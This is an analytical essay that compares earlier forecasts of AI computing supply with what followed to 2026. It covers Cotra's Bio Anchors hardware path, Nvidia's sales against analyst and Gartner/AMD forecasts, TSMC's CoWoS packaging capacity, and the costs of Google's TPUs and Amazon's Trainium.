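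Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and comparing launch prices overstates the average buyer's gains, but the evidence doesn't support Huang's much higher rate either. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) attributes part of that rate to mixing number formats, from 16 bits down to 4, and puts actual progress at little more than half that rate. Cotra's price path was therefore slightly pessimistic, but much closer to the actual outcome than the tournament's median, which implied a doubling only every 4.1 years.

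### From a training run to the world's stock

None of these growth rates is a forecast of the stock. To compare them with it, write the computation in the largest training run as a product:

*C* = *S* × *p* × *f* × *u* × *T*

*S* is the stock in H100e and *p* is the rated speed of one H100. The run uses a fraction *f* of the stock, at a fraction *u* of its rated speed, for a time *T*. The bridging assumption is that *f*, *u* and *T* stay constant, so the stock grows at the same rate as the largest run.

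In Cotra's path after 2025, spending doubles every 2 years (1.41x a year) and computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years (1.32x a year). Together they give growth of 1.87x a year, a doubling about every 13 months. The actual stock tripled in 2025 and, by Epoch AI's latest figure, grew 2.6x in a year. Starting from 15 million H100e, the stock would reach 28 million after a year at Cotra's rate and 39 million at 2.6x. If it grew 2.5x a year for five years, it would be more than four times as large as at Cotra's rate.

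Cotra's path up to 2025, by contrast, would have been too high as a forecast of the stock. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train in 2020, at a cost of perhaps $4.6 million. To get from there to her 2025 run, computation would have to grow 4.2x a year and spending 2.9x a year. This was a very good forecast of training runs, but Epoch AI's first estimate of the stock's growth from 2022 was 3.3x a year.

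Training computation and the world's stock of chips grew at different rates, contrary to the bridging assumption, because training runs became longer and the leading developers increased their share of the chips. *How AI Chips Are Made* cites a breakdown in which longer runs account for 33% of the growth in training computation. If this is a share of the logarithm of growth, holding run length constant reduces the growth rate from 4.1x to about 2.6x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the world's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is still less than 1% of a stock of 15 million H100e, so the largest run could grow faster than the stock for years.

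If training runs keep lengthening and the leaders' share keeps rising, the stock implied by Cotra's path grows even more slowly than 1.87x. The bridging assumption therefore brings her forecast closer to the actual growth, but the forecast is still too low. The 3.6x a year in *Projecting compute trends* is reasonable for training runs but would overstate the growth of the stock.

### Cotra's inputs against the record

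The table's 2025 values come from the rough check above. The growth in spending, also approximate, is the stock's growth of 2.6x divided by the improvement in computing per dollar.

| Input | Cotra's value | Record to 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $0.6 billion for a run of the size she forecast | Near, somewhat high |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | About 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Near, somewhat low |
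| Growth in computing per dollar | 1.32x a year | 1.4x to 1.5x for leading Nvidia chips since 2016 | Near, somewhat low |
| Growth in spending after 2025 | 1.41x a year | About 1.8x for all accelerators | Too low |
| Ceiling on spending for one run | 1% of GDP | Far from reached | Untested |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, is more favourable about spending. It calls Cotra "pretty close" on both spending and computing per dollar, and says the same of Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. This is fair for the period to 2025, over which she expected the cost of the largest training run to rise roughly 200-fold. It is harder to defend for the slower growth of 1.41x a year that she forecast afterwards. Her forecast covers only the largest run, and companies rarely disclose what that costs. But the leading developers'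 computing power is growing faster than the world total, so their budgets have probably grown by more than 1.41x a year too.

Cotra's dates for transformative AI came out late mainly because of algorithmic progress, the rate at which developers learn to get the same result from less computation, rather than hardware, according to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on a 2025 review by John Crox. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. She had also left out the lengthening of training runs. Such errors could put an AI forecast off by decades even if its chip forecast was nearly right.

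Cotra's 1% ceiling applies to spending on a single training run, and her path allows about $1.4 billion for the largest run in 2026. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, roughly 3% of US GDP. That figure is not comparable with the ceiling because it also covers buildings, experiments and the chips that serve users, none of which her model forecasts.

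## 2023 and 2024: Nvidia's sales exceed the forecasts

In 2020 Cotra underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025 by a factor of about 1.5. In May 2023 financial analysts underestimated Nvidia's sales over the following three months by at least the same factor. Research firms' and rival chipmakers' forecasts for the whole market several years ahead were also too low.

### The guidance of May 2023

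On May 24, 2023, NVIDIA (2023) forecast revenue of $11.00 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in July. Mehta and Nellis (2023), reporting for Reuters, put the analysts' average forecast at $7.15 billion, so Nvidia's forecast was 54% higher. Nvidia's market value rose by about $200 billion that evening.

The analysts were in effect predicting no growth, since Nvidia's revenue for the quarter just ended was $7.19 billion. *NVIDIA Reports Q1 FY2024 Earnings* (Smith, 2023) describes an industry-wide slump in chip demand over the preceding quarters. Nvidia's total revenue was 13% lower than a year earlier, with gaming down 38% and professional graphics down 53%. Data-center revenue had grown to a record $4.28 billion, but the declines elsewhere outweighed that growth. If the other businesses stayed level, the guidance implied about $8.1 billion from data centers, almost twice the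 previous quarter's figure.

Even the guidance was too low. Nvidia earned more than $10 billion from data centers in that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024*, and gaming had been adding over $2 billion a quarter. The table shows Epoch AI's compilation of the results by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Data-center revenue | Growth | Of which computing products | Growth |
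|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Feb 2022 to Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | | $11.3 billion | |
| 2024 (Feb 2023 to Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | 3.2x | $38.9 billion | 3.4x |
| 2025 (Feb 2024 to Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | 2.4x | $102.3 billion | 2.6x |

The growth factor fell in the second year, but the increase in dollars doubled, from $32.5 billion to $67.8 billion.

Analysts' forecasts for the next quarter soon improved. In May 2024 their average was $26.8 billion, only 4% below Nvidia's guidance of $28 billion (Fortune, 2024). By then they could work from a year of published results that already included the surge, which people forecasting a year or more ahead could not do.

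### Planned and estimated shipments

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023*, the number came from insiders linked to Nvidia and TSMC, and Nvidia declined to comment. The newspaper also reported a target of 1.5 to 2 million for 2024. The table compares these plans with the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

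| Calendar year | Reported plan for the H100 | Estimated H100s and H200s shipped | Estimate divided by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 500,000 to 550,000 | 889,000 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| 2024 | 1.5 to 2 million | 2.67 million | 1.3 to 1.8 |

More than half of 2023 had passed when these reports appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped 207,000 H100s by the end of June, so it needed to ship another 343,000 to reach 550,000. It shipped about 682,000 in the second half of the year, twice as many. In the last quarter it shipped 422,000, an annual rate of 1.7 million, which was within the range planned for 2024.

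Nvidia reportedly planned to triple production in 2024, and estimated shipments did grow 3.0x from 2023 to 2024. The planned total for 2024 was too low mainly because the 2023 level it started from was too low.

Epoch AI's estimate of 889,000 chips would be too high if its assumed price were too low. At its average price of about $30,700, those chips brought in $27 billion. To earn that from only 550,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to charge about $50,000 each, far above Epoch AI's price range. Jensen Huang's total of 4 million Hopper GPUs is 300,000 below Epoch AI's, but even if the whole difference were in 2023, Nvidia would still have shipped about 590,000 that year.

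AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023) found it unclear whether the 550,000 chips planned for 2023 included the slower versions for China. If they did, the gap was wider, because Epoch AI's estimate of 116,000 H800s, the Chinese version of the H100, would bring the 2023 total to just over 1 million. The 2024 estimate can be fairly compared with the plan even though it includes the H200, which was not yet on sale when the plan leaked. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, and Tom's Hardware describes the plan as one for making that die.

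The supply of logic wafers did not limit H100 production, but advanced packaging was much scarcer. Tom's Hardware estimated that TSMC could cut at most 65 H100 dies from a wafer, so 2 million chips would take about 31,000 wafers. That was roughly a fifth of one month's output from TSMC's production lines of that class.

### Forecasts of the whole market

In August 2023, the research firm Gartner (2023) forecast AI chip sales of $53.4 billion that year, $67.1 billion in 2024 and $119.4 billion in 2027. The forecast covered AI chips of every kind, including those in personal computers, cars and phones. Nvidia's data-center computing products alone brought in $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, 52% more than Gartner had forecast for the entire market in 2024.

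In May 2024 Gartner (2024) raised its forecast for 2024 by only 6%, to $71.3 billion, and predicted $92.0 billion for 2025. Nvidia alone passed the 2025 figure in 2024. The whole market probably passed the 2027 figure that year too. According to Epoch AI's database, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei sold roughly $22 billion of chips in 2024, which together with Nvidia's revenue makes about $124 billion. If the market didn't pass the 2027 figure in 2024, it did in 2025, when Nvidia's computing revenue reached $111.0 billion in the nine months to October.

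These dates are approximate because Gartner seems to value Nvidia's products at less than customers paid for them. Its estimate for 2023, published after the year had ended, was $53.7 billion. Subtracting Nvidia's $38.9 billion leaves $14.8 billion for all other AI chips, compared with $32.9 billion for 2022 by the same calculation. Those sales are unlikely to have halved during a boom. Gartner also put all accelerators in servers at $21 billion for 2024. A week earlier, Nvidia had reported data-center revenue of $22.6 billion for a single quarter, of which perhaps $18 billion to $19 billion came from computing products. Gartner may have left out the boards and servers that Nvidia sells with its processors.

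Gartner forecast growth of 26% for 2024 in its first report and 33% in its second, while Nvidia's computing revenue grew 2.6x. A difference in definition can explain a low sales forecast more easily than a low growth forecast.

AMD's forecasts cover a narrower market, data-center accelerators only. AMD sells these chips, so it has an interest in persuading investors that the market will be large. In June 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, predicted growth from about $30 billion that year to over $150 billion in 2027, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In December she raised the 2023 estimate to $45 billion, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023), and the 2027 forecast to more than $400 billion. Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) noted that expectations were changing rapidly.

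Su's forecast for 2027 had grown 2.7-fold in six months. A factor of 1.5 came from the higher estimate for 2023 and a factor of 1.8 from faster expected growth. So about 40% of the revision, measured in logarithms, came from AMD having underestimated the 2023 market, even though it sold accelerators itself.

Lisa Su's next forecast was less optimistic than it looked, because it implied a market of about $310 billion in 2027, well below her earlier forecast of $400 billion. Zuhair's *AMD's CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale* reports the new forecast as $500 billion by 2028, with growth of 60% a year. AMD then forecast more than $1 trillion by 2030, but CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* explains that this figure also covered general-purpose processors and networking. In July 2026, Su put the accelerator market at $200 billion in 2025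 and forecast $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*. S&P Global (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as a forecast for accelerators and systems, so the definition may have widened again.

| Forecaster and market | Date of forecast | Amount forecast | Year in which sales passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, all AI chips | August 2023 | $67.1 billion in 2024 | 2024 |
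| Gartner, all AI chips | August 2023 | $119.4 billion in 2027 | Probably 2024, at the latest 2025 |
| Gartner, all AI chips | May 2024 | $92.0 billion in 2025 | 2024 |
| AMD, data-center accelerators | June 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | 2025 |
| AMD, data-center accelerators | December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| AMD, data-center accelerators | June 2025 | $500 billion in 2028 | Not by the end of 2025 |

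Su's forecast of December 2023 has also been too low so far. Growth at a constant rate from $45 billion in 2023 to $400 billion in 2027 would have given $78 billion in 2024 and $134 billion in 2025. Nvidia alone sold more than $78 billion in 2024, and AMD's own figure for 2025 is $200 billion, about 50% above the forecast path. If the market grows by 45% a year from there, it will reach about $420 billion in 2027, close to Su's $400 billion. Discounting AMD's numbers because it has an interest in a large market would have made the forecast worse.

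### Why the forecasts were low

In May 2023, analysts lacked information that Nvidia had. Huang told Reuters that new demand had become "incredibly steep" in January, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia had some chips to sell because it had begun full production of the H100 in August 2022, and it ordered substantially more supply for the second half of 2023. Outsiders couldn't see these orders, and the latest results Nvidia had published came from a period when its total revenue was falling. Extending that trend would not have produced $11 billion.

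Forecasters had less excuse that August, because Nvidia had already announced the surge. Yet Gartner's growth rates hardly differed from the previous year's. It estimated growth of 21% for 2023, and its forecast for 2027 implies an average of 21% a year after 2024. Its broad definition of the market may have contributed, since an average growth rate is a poor guide when one part of a market is growing much faster than the rest. Nvidia's data-center computing revenue was only about a quarter of Gartner's total for 2022. If that quarter had grown to 3.4 times its size and all other sales had stayed flat, the total would have risen by 62% in 2023.

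The insiders behind the *Financial Times* reports presumably knew about the orders, but a plan made in August could include only the packaging and memory that suppliers then expected to deliver. Their numbers were most likely low because Nvidia and its suppliers found more capacity than they had counted on.

Demand was also hard to predict because a small number of buyers placed very large orders. *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists some of those placed in 2023. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, ordered 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, and the startup Inflection AI planned to have 22,000 by December. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent together ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024. Orders were larger in 2024, when Google ordered more than 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for well over $10 billion and Meta placed a $10 billion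 order, according to reports collected by Data Center Dynamics.

When a supplier has thousands of small customers, unexpected orders and cancellations tend to offset each other, but a single $10 billion order equals about a tenth of Nvidia's computing revenue for fiscal 2025. The large buyers were also competing with one another, so when one raised its budget, the others had a reason to do the same. Most of the extra money went to Nvidia. Fortune (2024) put its market share at 90% and described Microsoft, Google and Amazon as having no realistic alternative.

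### Whether double ordering inflated demand

Skeptics in 2023 thought many of these orders might not reflect real demand. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, or place the same order with several sellers and keep whichever delivery arrives first. Once supply catches up, they cancel the rest, and the manufacturer is left with unsold chips. The concern was reasonable because Nvidia had had surpluses before.

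Double counting, which is different from double ordering, affected some estimates of demand. DeepLearning.AI warned that one tally of the H100s companies wanted might include both the chips cloud providers bought and the computing that customers rented from them. Such a tally would overstate demand without adding to Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia is paid for each chip only once.

Nvidia delivered three times as many H100s and H200s in 2024 as in 2023, and customers paid for them. If duplicate orders had been a large part of demand, sales should have fallen once Nvidia could deliver more. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly shipments of these chips rose from 551,000 at the start of 2024 to 791,000 in the third quarter. They fell to 681,000 in the fourth, but Nvidia also shipped its first 201,000 B200s, so the combined computing power of H100, H200 and B200 shipments rose by 50%.

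Customers had a good reason to cancel orders in 2024, because Nvidia had announced the much faster Blackwell chips in March. But Huang predicted in May that demand would continue to exceed supply for both generations (Wu and King, 2024). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but sales confirmed his prediction. In November, Nellis, Soni and Bajwa (2024) reported that the main question for investors was still how many chips Nvidia could supply.

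Despite these sales, some orders may not have been genuine, because buyers could have canceled and lost their places to others who were waiting. Nvidia also helped to finance some of the demand for its own chips by investing in CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion with H100s as collateral. But at $30,000 per chip, CoreWeave's order was worth at most $1.2 billion, about 3% of Nvidia's computing revenue for fiscal 2024.

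Nvidia's data-center revenue was $131.4 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Sales should have dropped in 2025 if buyers had stockpiled chips in 2024 that they would otherwise have bought the following year.

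## Advanced packaging from the 2023 shortage to the 2025 expansion

To triple its H100 and H200 shipments in 2024, Nvidia needed TSMC to package about three times as many of them. On TSMC's July 2023 earnings call (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company had no problem supplying logic wafers for AI chips but could hardly meet all the demand for CoWoS packaging. He expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024.

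Logic wafers were easier to get than CoWoS capacity because AI chips shared wafer production lines with many other products. Server AI processors brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue. Demand for almost everything else was weak, and TSMC expected its total revenue to fall by about 10% in 2023, so AI chips could use some of the idle wafer capacity. CoWoS lines had few customers outside AI, and phone makers did not use them, so TSMC had to build more capacity rather than shift it from other products.

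### What an interposer does

In a CoWoS package, the processor and its memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory exchanges data over 1,024 parallel connections, so an H100 with five active stacks needs more than 5,000. Conventional packaging cannot fit so many wires into so little space, but an interposer can because TSMC prints its wiring by lithography, as it does on a chip.

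Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) is named for the order of its steps. TSMC attaches the processors and memory to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer into separate packages and mounts each on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server. Analysts therefore measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month, which are separate from the wafers that the processors are cut from.

The H100 uses CoWoS-S, whose interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC introduced CoWoS-L for the larger Blackwell packages. It places small silicon bridges only where dense wiring is needed and uses cheaper material elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-L started with lower yields, and a mask change solved the problem by late 2024.

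### From packaging wafers to chips

The number of chips that a packaging line can complete in a month is

chips = *W* × *n* × *y*

where *W* is the number of packaging wafers, *n* is the number of interposers that fit on one wafer, and *y* is the yield, the share of packages that work.

Finding *n* requires an estimate of the interposer's size. The H100's processor die covers about 814 square millimeters, according to the performance figures in AI 2027, and the B200 has two dies of roughly that size. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimeters for each memory stack and a 3-millimeter margin at the wafer's edge. The table's estimates include another 2 millimeters in each direction for gaps. The yields in the table are also assumptions. The 97% yield for CoWoS-S is the middle of Epoch AI's range, and the 92% yield for CoWoS-L is illustrative.

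| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 |
| Memory stacks | 6 | 8 |
| Interposer, in millimeters | 50 × 35 | 57 × 54 |
| Interposers per wafer | 28 | 16 |
| Yield | 97% | 92% |
| Chips from 10,000 wafers | 272,000 | 147,000 |
| Computing power of those chips | 272,000 H100e | 339,000 H100e |

A wafer holds just over half as many B200s as H100s. But each B200 counts as 2.3 H100e, so the same packaging capacity delivers about 25% more computing power. A forecaster who assumes that every wafer is used for H100s will therefore predict too many chips and too little computing power.

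At a yield of 80% instead of 92%, 10,000 wafers would produce 128,000 B200s. Each failed package would also destroy two good processor dies and eight memory stacks, which cost far more than the packaging itself and are not included in the formula.

Packages are still getting larger. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that TSMC is producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once (26 by 33 millimeters). The company plans to reach nine times and eventually 14 times that size. At 14 times, a square package would be about 110 millimeters wide, and only three would fit on a round wafer, leaving about half of it empty. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC is developing CoPoS, a process that uses panels instead of round wafers, to control future costs.

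### Why TSMC could not simply build faster

Packaging accounted for a small share of an accelerator's price. Epoch AI estimates that processing a wafer costs $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. Based on the numbers in the table, that is about $440 per H100 and $1,150 per B200, chips that Nvidia sold for $22,000 or more. Nvidia could easily have paid several times as much for packaging, but paying more would not have immediately added production lines.

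A new packaging line needs clean-room space and machines, and TSMC has to test the process and raise its yield before customers will rely on it. Wei's estimate that the shortage would last until late 2024 implied a wait of more than a year. Once a line is running, packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks before Nvidia can ship the chip, so capacity added in November mostly supplies the following quarter's sales.

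TSMC was also unsure how much to build. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said on the company's July 2023 earnings call that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term. The company was holding its total capital spending near the bottom of a planned range of $32 billion to $36 billion. On the same call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether there might be too much packaging capacity after 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

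Wei described the same difficulty three years later in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He believed each customer gave him an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because several customers may be planning to win the same business. TSMC therefore discounts their forecasts and checks the progress of their data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. This protects TSMC from a surplus but makes a shortage more likely when the customers turn out to be right.

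### Planned and estimated capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The wafer figures in the table are outside analysts' estimates, which Epoch AI compiled from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes. The growth factors are ratios between the midpoints of the estimated ranges.

| Year | TSMC's plan | Outside expectation | Estimated wafers per month at year's end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
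| 2023 | Expansion "as quickly as possible", no figure | No comparable figure | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 2x (July 2023) | 2x by the end of 2024 (Counterpoint Research) | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 1.6x, as reported by AI 2027 | About 2x (AI 2027, April 2025) | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | 1.6x, as reported by AI 2027 | About 2x (AI 2027, April 2025) | 90,000 to 110,000 (forecast) | 1.4x |

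TSMC exceeded its plan for 2024. Wei first told analysts that the company would add "roughly probably 2x", which TSMC later corrected to a doubling from 2023 to 2024. Counterpoint Research took the doubling to refer to capacity at the end of 2024. Even the lowest estimate for 2024 is 2.2 times the highest for 2023.

TSMC probably exceeded its plan again in 2025, though the margin is less certain. Capacity grew by 1.6x to 2.1x, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Epoch AI's more precise figures of about 39,000 and 66,000 wafers give 1.7x.

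AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by Romeo Dean, predicted in April 2025 that TSMC would expand its packaging capacity faster than the 1.6x a year it had announced. It cited the expansion in 2024, which it put at 2.5x, and expected about 2x a year from then on. Capacity did grow faster than 1.6x in 2025, but it is not on course to keep doubling. The analysts' midpoints rise 2.7x from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, compared with 2.6x under TSMC's plan and 4x at Dean's rate. If the analysts' forecast for 2026 is correct, the faster growth in 2025 will have made capacity available earlier without adding much to the two-year total.

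Dean then reduced his 2x to 1.65x because he expected more advanced packages to be harder to make. The change from the H100 to the B200 does not support that reduction. Even after allowing for the lower yield, a wafer of the larger B200 packages carries about 29 working processor dies, compared with 27 on a wafer of H100s.

Year-end figures also understate how much production grew in 2025. If capacity rose evenly between the year-end estimates, TSMC could process about 312,000 packaging wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025, or 2.1 times as many. On the current forecast, it could process about 1.02 million in 2026, 1.6 times the 2025 total. These annual totals determine how many chips Nvidia and its competitors can sell in a year, so Dean's figure of 1.65x was too low for 2025, although his figure of 2x for raw capacity looks slightly high when measured at year's end.

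### TSMC's guidance for AI revenue

TSMC has disclosed more about its AI revenue than about its packaging lines. In July 2023 it forecast that revenue from server AI processors would grow by close to 50% a year for five years, and that their share of its total revenue would rise from 6% to the low teens. Five years of 50% growth would multiply that revenue by 7.6.

AI accelerators reached a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, MarketBeat reports. TSMC thus passed the share it had forecast in 2023 for about 2027 or 2028 at least two years early. The 2023 forecast used a slightly broader definition that included general-purpose processors used for AI, which would make the forecast share easier to reach.

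TSMC later forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-40s percentage a year, according to a summary by VectorShift. The rate was lower than in 2023, but it applied to revenue that the boom had already increased. In January 2026 TSMC raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s for the five years from 2024 to 2029, according to SemiWiki. Growth of 57% a year instead of 45% would raise expected revenue in 2029 by about half. When an analyst asked for an update in July 2026, Wei declined to give a number because it kept rising, and said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before".

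TSMC also raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026, from close to 30% in January that year to slightly more than 40% in July. By October the forecast was 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

These revisions suggest that TSMC's revenue guidance is a poor basis for predicting packaging capacity, because the company was building for much more demand than it was willing to promise its shareholders. Dean cited the expected 50% growth in AI demand as a reason TSMC would not expand its packaging lines too aggressively. If capacity had grown by 50% a year from the end of 2023, it would have reached about 33,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, less than half of what analysts estimate.

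### How much of the supply AI chips used

Epoch AI's components study measures how tight each part of the supply chain was. It starts with Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold each quarter, and adds chips that the companies had made but not sold. It then calculates the amounts of logic wafers, packaging wafers and memory those chips required, and divides each amount by the estimated world supply.

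Manufacturers use these components before the finished chips appear in sales figures. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a sale, so it assigns two thirds of the packaging for chips sold in a given quarter to the previous quarter. The table shows the four companies' combined share of CoWoS capacity.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% |
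| First quarter of 2025 | 99% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 83% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% |

For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI first found that the four companies used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of the HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic output. It concluded that packaging and memory had been the main limits on production. Its later, more detailed version gives about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. The CoWoS share was higher in the first version partly because Epoch AI compared chips sold in 2025 with capacity from November 2024 to November 2025, which included more of the shortage and less of the later expansion.

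Despite AI's small share of logic production, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes TSMC's logic lines as heavily used, mostly for other products. AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding those customers, but they could not do the same for packaging. Nvidia alone used about 59% of all CoWoS capacity in 2025, up from 53% in 2024.

The quarterly shares are less certain than the annual ones. They depend on the analysts' capacity estimates, and a 10% error in those in either direction would change the last quarter's 84% to 76% or 93%. For the first quarter of 2025, many of Epoch AI's simulations showed the four companies using more packaging than existed, so at least one input to those simulations must be wrong. The annual estimates agree better with outside figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to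 JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, where Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, but JP Morgan counts everything made through Broadcom, which may include other companies' chips.

### Whether packaging set the pace

Packaging probably limited the number of accelerators until early 2025. TSMC told its investors in 2023 that packaging was limiting supply, and the four companies were using almost all of the packaging capacity when the next expansion arrived.

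Packaging growth also matches the growth in computing power. The number of packaging wafers rose 2.1x in 2025. If every wafer had also switched from H100s to B200s, computing power would have risen 2.6x to 2.8x, depending on whether the B200s went into ordinary servers or faster racks. Epoch AI's estimate for all new computing power is 2.7x. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because companies packaged many other chips in both years, but it makes a large increase in production without more packaging unlikely.

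From the second quarter of 2025, the evidence points away from packaging as the main constraint. The four companies' share of CoWoS capacity fell to about 85%, while memory became scarcer. However, Epoch AI cites industry reports that inventories built up for CoWoS-S in the middle of the year while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needed, stayed tight. A combined total for the two hides the CoWoS-L shortage. In October 2025, TSMC was still working to close the gap between packaging supply and demand, according to Futu's summary of its earnings call.

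Packaging capacity does not always become usable computing power. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, leaving the company with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could not sell. According to Epoch AI, most of them were packaged in late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging capacity was tightest. At 27 chips per wafer, the unsold chips took up about 24,000 wafers. With enough memory, Nvidia could have used the same capacity for about 650,000 H200s, roughly twice as many as it sold in the first quarter of 2025.

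Wei's July 2023 forecast shows why a shortage is poor evidence of a bad capacity forecast. He expected TSMC to double its capacity in 2024 and the shortage to ease around the end of that year. Capacity grew by more than he had forecast, but the shortage was at its worst at the end of 2024 and didn't ease until the spring of 2025. TSMC had underestimated demand, not its ability to expand. A forecaster who knew the exact number of packaging lines in advance could have predicted chip production fairly well, but would still have been surprised by how many chips customers wanted.

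Packaging capacity appears to be falling short of demand again. In July 2026 Wei said it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", although by the analysts' estimates it was about six times as large as at the end of 2023. TSMC had set aside roughly $6 billion to $13 billion for packaging, testing, masks and other items, which was 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion.

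Wei welcomed competition from Intel's EMIB-T packaging process, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy more logic wafers from TSMC. Asianet Newsable reports that Intel is preparing to supply the packaging for customers' new products in 2027. Forecasts that count only TSMC's packaging lines, as most have since 2023, will then miss part of the supply.

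## Chips designed by Google, Amazon and other buyers

Most of the CoWoS capacity that Nvidia did not use in 2025 went to Google, Amazon and AMD. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips and also design chips for their own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that for every 100 H100e Nvidia shipped in 2023, Google received about 18 H100e of TPUs. The estimate rises to 22 for 2024 and 31 for the first three quarters of 2025.

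Google was already getting most of its new computing power from its own TPUs in May 2024, when Fortune wrote that it had no realistic alternative to Nvidia. That year it received TPUs equivalent to about 730,000 H100s. Its purchases from Nvidia, at roughly 8% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, come to the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s.

### Why a TPU costs its buyer less

Broadcom, which engineers the TPU and orders it from TSMC for Google, charges a much smaller markup than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and sells for about $12,000, while Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for about $37,000 as part of a rack.

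The TPUv7 costs about $2,200 per H100e to make, and the B200 about $2,500. But Google pays $5,100 per H100e for the TPUv7, while Nvidia's customers pay $14,600 for the B200. Some of that gap isn't profit, because Nvidia's price covers other parts of the rack and Google has to pay its own chip designers. At a 75% gross margin on the chip alone, a B200 would still sell for about $10,000 per H100e, twice what Google pays for the TPUv7.

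Amazon designs Trainium at Annapurna Labs, a chip company it acquired. It also uses two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. A Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $5,900 per H100e.

### TPU deliveries by generation

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from the end of October 2022 to early November 2025. The last column divides Google's estimated price by each chip's computing power.

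| Chip | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i | 30,000 | 0.07 | 2,000 | $33,000 |
| TPU v4 | 263,000 | 0.14 | 36,000 | $24,000 |
| TPU v5e | 2.36 million | 0.20 | 468,000 | $14,000 |
| TPU v5p | 665,000 | 0.46 | 308,000 | $13,000 |
| TPU v6e | 2.26 million | 0.93 | 2.10 million | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | 80,000 | 2.33 | 187,000 | $5,100 |

The TPU v4 cost about as much per H100e as an H100, although it would cost half as much if the chips were compared on 16-bit performance. The large drop in cost per H100e came with the v6e, which has more than four times the v5e's computing power for about 1.5 times the price.

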